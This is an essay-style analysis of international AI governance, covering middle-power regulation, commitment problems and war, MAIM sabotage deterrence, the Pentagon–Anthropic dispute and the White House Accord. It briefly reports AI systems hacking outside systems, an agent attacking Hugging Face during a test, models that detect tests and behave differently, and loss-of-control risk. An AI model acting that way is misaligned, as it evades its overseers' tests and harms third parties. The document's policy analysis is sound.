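Leicht thinks middle powers are wrong to try to control how AI is built. Schwab and colleagues attribute three arguments to him. First, the EU keeps delaying its own law, and enforcing it against American developers is politically risky. Second, no international agreement can bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Third, European technology rules used to spread partly because few politicians abroad paid attention to them, but many now pay attention to AI rules. He concludes that middle powers should instead govern how people use AI within their own borders.

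*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) proposes an economic strategy for middle powers based on adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Leicht and Ball think middle powers can compete with the leaders at this, and perhaps beat them. The economist Cristina Caffarra objects that the strategy would make Europe more dependent. Her blog post *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) warns that tying European industry to American AI companies is a "recipe for further capture".

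Leicht is probably right that no European fine will persuade Washington to slow its companies down. But rules on use can't prevent a disaster that begins before anyone outside the company uses the model, as the Hugging Face attack did. His advice would leave middle powers dependent on American and Chinese regulators for protection against loss of control, the danger that most concerns advocates of a limit on training.

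### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues measured how much middle powers regulate AI by reading the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They chose jurisdictions where no developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, their threshold for the frontier. France and Canada qualified because their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below it. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

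Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, and 11 had them in all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in every area. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a developer to have its model evaluated.

The binding rules mostly apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because regulators already had authority over them. Four-fifths of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act. Several countries have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

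A count of provisions gives a short clause the same weight as a detailed duty, and it doesn't show whether anyone enforces either. The totals may also change soon, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers. Still, the study supports part of Leicht's criticism, since middle powers have barely regulated frontier model developers. It also shows that governments could fill many of the gaps through domestic law. A parliament can give its evaluation body the power to demand access or block a sale without waiting for a treaty.

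### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

Organisations open to every state, unlike a coalition, could include both leaders and the countries that have no influence over either. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

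The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss the summary at the dialogue, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither may deal with military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre, set a binding limit or punish anyone. Chatham House adds that the UN usually seeks consensus, which tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

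The panel could still help governments agree on how dangerous the models are, since many will trust it more than an American company or a Chinese ministry. But the panel has no right to see companies' unreleased models, so its evidence may be out of date in the cases that matter most.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China presented the organisation as a way to share technology, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate standards. The proposal contained no inspections or penalties. Many developing countries care more about getting AI than about restricting it, so the offer could attract a large membership. China would gain influence over standards, but an organisation that spread AI without American participation would do nothing to limit the development of the most advanced systems.

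The EU is also seeking a global pact, and renewed its push after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk. The Commission is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Congress can pass domestic limits or hold hearings, but the president negotiates treaties, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The election therefore makes a binding pact only slightly more likely before 2029.

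### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House expects a durable system of AI governance to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. The obstacles it describes include the rivalry between the two leading countries, companies knowing far more about their models than regulators do, and governments no longer agreeing on basic facts. It thinks a shock could overcome these obstacles, and most experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey also expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent.

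Waiting for a crisis is a dangerous plan if the first one could be irreversible. Even a limited disaster doesn't produce good rules by itself, because frightened governments tend to use whatever laws and organisations they already have. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House partly agrees, since it expects a crisis to help only where there are institutions to build on.

Governments can agree on new rules quickly after a disaster if they already have an institution to build on. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl is the best example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring them to report such accidents promptly. They moved that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on reporting the year before. After the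 financial crash of 2008, governments similarly created the Financial Stability Board by enlarging a forum that was ten years old.

COVID-19 shows that a disaster and an existing institution may not be enough to get a treaty in place. WHO was almost 72 years old when the pandemic began, and nearly seven years later the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature. Governments joining the Chernobyl convention only had to agree to share information after an accident, but for the Pandemic Agreement they have to settle who gives up vaccines and money. So a disaster is more likely to lead to rules on reporting AI incidents than to limits on building AI.

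The events of 2026 fit this pattern on a small scale. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commission could demand answers from American companies because the EU had passed a law two years earlier. The law didn't clearly cover models in testing, and the Commission has so far asked questions but imposed no limits. Middle powers that want to respond more strongly to a future crisis could extend their laws to unreleased models now, agree on which incidents companies must report, and give their evaluation bodies the power to act.

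## Why a changing ranking endangers agreements

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. All three could accept the ratio at the time, but by the 1930s Japan's naval leaders wanted equality. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and from the end of 1936 it was free of the limits. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way, whether two governments sign it or twenty, because AI may change their relative power while the agreement is in force. A state whose relative power is declining may also start a war while it can still win.

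### A promise that nobody can enforce

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so rational governments should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail. Each side may hide its real strength to get better terms. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's terms once it can demand better ones.

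Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One has a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, and would suffer damage worth 0.2 in fighting it. Victory would give it the whole prize in both periods, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 in the second period. To keep the peace, its rival can offer it the entire first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival needs to leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

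| Its chance of winning in the second period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both states in this example understand each other and know the odds, and both would like to avoid the losses of a war. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will later have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

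*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a rising state can sometimes credibly offer its rival more. The example assumes that the rising state, once strong, takes everything the two sides save by not fighting. If it instead kept only what it could expect from a war (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, assuming war costs both sides the same), it could leave its rival 0.4. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to the rival, and the two could avoid war. But if the prize lasted a third period at the same odds, the rival would get 1.9 from fighting at once and at most 1.6 from peace, so even the most generous credible offer would fail.

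Powell also shows why speed matters. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning from one period to the next and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden fall of more than 0.25 is enough. A fall of 0.5 would lead to war if it came all at once, but five steps of 0.1 would not meet the condition. If war destroys half the prize or more, no fall is large enough. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, which is reassuring, but a state might expect a cyberattack on a rival's data centre to cost it very little.

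The First World War shows how this fear can combine with other causes. German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have made a stronger Russia keep that promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

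### How often does overtaking lead to war?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He argued that an even balance of power is dangerous because war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler found that the major wars they studied between the strongest contenders all broke out while one was overtaking another. But about half of the overtakings in their data did not lead to war.

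Graham Allison of Harvard made the idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athenian growth. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

Critics have mostly attacked the choice of cases. Allison's Harvard colleague Joseph Nye objected that it isn't clear what counts as a case. Historians also notice wars more readily than rivalries that didn't lead to war. If the list missed 12 peaceful cases, the share ending in war would fall from 75 to 43 per cent. Some of the listed cases also fit the pattern of a rising power overtaking a leading one badly. Japan's economy was only about a fifth the size of America's when the two countries went to war in 1941, and the Soviet Union never came close to overtaking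 the United States economically. Neither of Allison's two cases since 1945 led to war, and nuclear weapons may be the reason.

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that the most dangerous state is a rising power that thinks its rise is about to end. Germany in 1914 fits their account as well as it fits Allison's, because it had been catching up with Britain while worrying about Russia.

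Allison's 75 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. The commitment problem is a better guide because it identifies the warning sign, a large and fast change in power that one side expects and can still prevent.

China is more likely than the United States to expect its relative position in AI to weaken. It has about a seventh as much computing power, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap, though nobody knows how quickly. Many American officials fear that China's factories, navy and growing nuclear arsenal will shift power toward China. Both governments could conclude that their relative position will weaken, which would make each reluctant to sign an agreement that fixed today's shares of power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk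 of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed a way to prevent such a change. It was written by three Americans: Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into dominance. If every government expected this, none should try to gain dominance that way. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

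In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. States would make clear in advance how they would escalate, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human involvement. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before a rival becomes too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

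MAIM deals with the commitment problem because the weaker state would not have to trust any promise about how its rival would behave once dominant. But it would work only if each side could see the other's progress, sabotage its AI projects and keep the conflict from spreading.

A government has to know when its rival is close to the point that would justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never defined which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threat. They also expect the final stage of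 automated research to take months or years, which would leave time to act.

The evidence from 2026 supports the critics on this point. METR needed months of access to Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar estimate from stolen documents, and its government might have to risk a war based on that estimate.

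Frontier AI projects are hard to hide from rivals because they need enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to conceal easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax. But a developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have hit. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites fifteen years after the worm was discovered, so the worm had at most delayed the programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

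A delay could still be useful if the aim is to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. Suppose an American project leads a Chinese one by eight months and sabotage delays the American project by six. China then trails by only two months, at least until the United States retaliates. A delay is less useful against loss of control, because a dangerous system still arrives unless somebody uses the extra time to make it safe.

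**Controlled escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that better computer security could rule out milder options, such as secret sabotage and cyberattacks, and leave only missiles.

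This makes it hard to decide how secure AI projects should be. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. But weak security that lets China sabotage a laboratory may also let criminals steal from it. When Anthropic delays a model to improve its security, it reduces the risk of theft but, by the logic of MAIM, gives China more reason to worry.

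Past sabotage is only a partial guide to how attacks on a rival's AI projects would go. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American cyberattacks on North Korea's programme, and the attacks on Iran. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and North Korea kept building them. No state has openly attacked the most valuable industry of a nuclear-armed great power.

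In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of the whole sequence. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25 per cent chance that the whole sequence occurs. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China causes that much delay and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how close MAIM comes to war even when it succeeds.

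Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM, because frightened governments will consider sabotage. They are probably right, and clear communication would make a mistaken attack less likely. That is a good reason to discuss red lines, but a weaker reason to rely on threats to enforce them.

Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects harder to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one side complete dominance. By Powell's formula, such a slow change would be much less likely to cause a war. Mazarr's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks instead of trying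 to win the race or slow it down. If progress were sudden, neither plan would do much, and a well-protected project would be very hard for anyone else to stop.

### Three ways to lose a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Losing control could be the worst of the three, because it would harm everyone, including the country that won the race.

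They doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and neither the United States nor China is likely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary commercial research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a smaller change in the balance of power than superintelligence could bring. A crisis over Taiwan could also become more dangerous, because the United States and China both depend on Taiwanese chips.

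AI makes miscalculation easier because nobody can count it as they count aircraft or missiles. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon thinks this disagreement was a major cause of the war. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without revealing how it planned to win. Two governments with secret AI models could misjudge each other in the same way.

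Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see little sign of it in China's public statements and actions, and they blame American technology companies for much of the talk of a race. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but the warning is still useful because China may feel compelled to start racing if American leaders act as though it already were.

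Their main recommendation is to share research on keeping AI under control, since no country gains from a rival's accident. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make loss of control less likely, but it would not solve the commitment problem. A reliable way to control superintelligence would also make it more useful to a government that wanted to dominate its rivals.

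### Agreements that could survive a shift

A rising state can't credibly promise to share its gains later, but it can give up some of the sources of its new strength now. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. In the two-period example, the declining state has no reason to fight if its later chance of winning is at least 0.4, so the rising state can still become the stronger of the two.

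For AI, a share of the computing power would therefore reassure a rival more than a promise of future profits. The rival could own part of a joint project or keep monitored data centres on its own territory, but it might use this computing power to get ahead. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. American policy is currently moving towards tighter limits on China's access to chips, not towards sharing computing power.

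The terms of a limit should also not depend on who is ahead. The naval treaty of 1922 fixed the ranking in its text, so once the other powers refused Japan equality, Japan could change its rank only by leaving the treaty. A ban on letting AI design its own successors unsupervised would bind whichever country first became able to do so. Governments could also agree to slow down whenever any developer's model passed a certain test. Unlike a fixed limit on computation, such limits would not become outdated as algorithms improved. They are harder to check, however, because some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. MIRI prefers limits on chip production and large data centres, which inspectors can see much earlier. A treaty could combine the two approaches by capping computing power and lowering the cap when tests show that smaller amounts have become dangerous.

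Inspections need to begin while neither side is close to dominance. A leader about to win has little reason to let inspectors in, and by Tan's reasoning, news that one side is nearly ready could make the other rush. MIRI notes that a government can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, so threats alone are a poor way to obtain inspections. Inspectors will also have to work faster as AI research speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a government that cheats for three months between visits makes as much progress as it once would have in six.

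## Companies as rivals, partners and instruments of states

Companies own nearly all the laboratories and data centres that produce frontier AI, so inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would work mostly on private property. A government that signed one would have to make its own companies obey it. Some writers doubt that governments are still strong enough to do this. Others worry more about what a government could do with the companies' technology.

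### The technopolar thesis

The British political economist Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that governments were losing authority. Some of it had passed from weak states to strong ones, and more had passed to markets and the companies that dominate them. But some had vanished, leaving nobody to do certain jobs that governments used to do. Slowing a dangerous race between AI companies could become another job that nobody does.

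Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, went further in 2021, describing a "technopolar" world in which a few technology companies rival states for influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argued that these companies hold a form of sovereignty over digital space because they built it and set its rules. His main example was their response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without an order from any government, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used.

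Bremmer was too harsh in judging Congress and the courts powerless by comparison. The House of Representatives impeached Trump a week later, and prosecutors eventually charged more than 1,500 people. In 2025, with Trump back in office, Facebook's owner Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, extended the argument to AI. They wanted AI companies to attend international summits and sign agreements, because governments neither understood nor controlled the technology. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer changed his forecast. He now expected a divided world, with companies shaping the state in America and the state commanding companies in China.

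No company has all the strengths of a pole, but a company with one or two of them might still be able to defeat a rule on AI.

### Money and knowledge

OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That valuation is roughly equal to the annual output of Indonesia, a country of about 280 million people.

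Such comparisons make companies look stronger than they are. A valuation is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits, while GDP is a single year's output. Indonesia will produce another $1.4 trillion next year. Sales also overstate a company's output because they include work done by suppliers. A company that buys computing power for $8 billion and resells it for $10 billion adds only $2 billion to GDP.

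Governments can also compel people to pay taxes, whereas a company has to persuade customers and investors to give it money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about two dollars for every dollar of sales. By comparison, the US federal government spends $50 billion in less than three days.

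Investment is a more informative comparison because it shows who pays for research and therefore who chooses its direction. In 2025, American private investment in AI was not far below China's military budget the year before, and more than 80 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research. Segal points out that public money drove earlier discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, so officials knew a good deal about those technologies from the start.

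Outsiders often have to ask AI companies for access. METR, for example, could study Anthropic's internal data only with the company's permission. Governments have their own testers, but those testers need access to a model and some idea of what to look for. Of all the companies' powers, this knowledge is the hardest for a government to match quickly. Even if a law forces a company to hand over documents, the government still needs officials who understand them.

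### Infrastructure, rules and force

Bremmer's best example concerned control of infrastructure. In 2022 Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after the Russian invasion. Months later Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so it could attack Russian ships with drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. But the following year it signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

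An AI company has similar control over a model that runs on its own servers. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or online content. But the government of the country where the servers are located can also restrict their use. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic block foreigners from using its best models with only a letter.

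Companies also make rules by deciding what their models will refuse to do, and Segal thinks their technical standards could pre-empt government regulation. Governments increasingly want companies at their meetings. AI executives joined the G7 summit of leading industrial democracies in 2026, much as Bremmer and Suleyman had recommended, but only the governments could make commitments for their countries.

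No AI company has an army, a police force or prisons. The East India Company, which Bremmer mentions as an early corporate power, had about 200,000 soldiers at the start of the nineteenth century and ruled much of India, but Parliament took away its territories anyway in 1858. An AI company in a dispute with its own government can rely only on lawyers, public opinion and the government's need for its products.

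### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

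On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

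Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could neither see how officials used it nor interfere with it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Officials had also kept negotiating a contract after the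 ban, which the judge thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels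 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The appeals court's worry makes more sense for future models than for the one already installed. A company can't access a model on a classified network, but it can train its next model to refuse certain orders before delivery. Even so, the Pentagon could simply have bought something else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

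Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". One company's restrictions achieve little if a rival will supply the same service without them. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

The California court's ruling protects companies that criticise the government, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. A company that wants military contracts therefore still has a reason to drop its safety limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned other companies could also face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the appeals ruling stands.

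### The White House Accord

By September the same government was asking AI companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

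1. Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that problems are fixed.

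The Super Intelligence Accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee might oversee the industry. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that nobody knows who would sit on the committee or whether its decisions would have any force. The accord does not rule out later laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

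Outside audits could still help, because an auditor may find problems that a company's staff missed or its managers ignored. On the day of the signing, Basu reports, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But an auditor can do little if the company is free to ignore the findings. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

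### The antitrust suit

A voluntary agreement to slow AI development could expose companies to antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but companies that each decide to slow down for their own reasons do not violate it. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public speeches alone are weak evidence of one.

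A real agreement would be legally risky even with good motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Companies could still pace themselves without an agreement by watching each other, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They would face less antitrust risk if Congress required them to slow down, because complying with a law is not conspiring.

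### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

| Proposal | Main difference |
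|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release does not cover everything a company does with a model before releasing it. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face during a test, and it would not stop a company from keeping its best model private and using it for research. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could see such work. The act is also the only one of the three drafts that would let the government slow a race directly. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if it were signed in mid-2027,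 it would take full effect around the end of 2028.

### How China directs its companies

In November 2020 Chinese officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. In 2021 officials fined his other company, Alibaba, about $2.8 billion. Bremmer dates Beijing's "total control" of its technology industry from this crackdown. Segal describes looser control. He says companies and the state don't always want the same things, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it.

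Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the Chinese public. The Communist Party can also change policy quickly. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A few months later, the commerce ministry drafted export controls that could require licences for some of the best open models.

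But the party doesn't run the laboratories, and following its directions can set them back. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. China's government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would require such control.

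If Beijing accepted a limit on AI training, it could probably impose it on Chinese companies faster than Washington could on American ones. But other countries would find it harder to check whether the Chinese companies were complying. American courts made the Pentagon publish its reasons for punishing Anthropic, and a former OpenAI employee can talk to a newspaper. A Chinese company has little chance of winning a public case against its own military, so a treaty with China would have to rely more on inspectors.

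### Who benefits from the idea of a race?

American companies often argue against regulation by pointing to China. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examine technology companies, investors and their allies as brokers in the rivalry. These brokers tell Washington what China is doing and gain from the policies that follow. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, gives much of the evidence:

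- In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it.
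- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

Companies have argued for opposite policies in the name of the same goal, an American win in AI. Anthropic says the United States must win and should therefore restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and Trump's has been closer to Nvidia's. Industry clearly influences policy, but no single company controls the outcome.

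The article also argues that the race is partly imaginary. China's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in an earlier article, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that the race to AGI is in practice "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and their companies' models stayed within months of the American frontier in 2026. These companies spend far less than American ones, but that could reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest. Critics could also question the interests behind the article, which discloses that Transformer's main funder supported organisations that helped shape Biden's export controls. However, the article criticises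 the race narrative those controls were based on.

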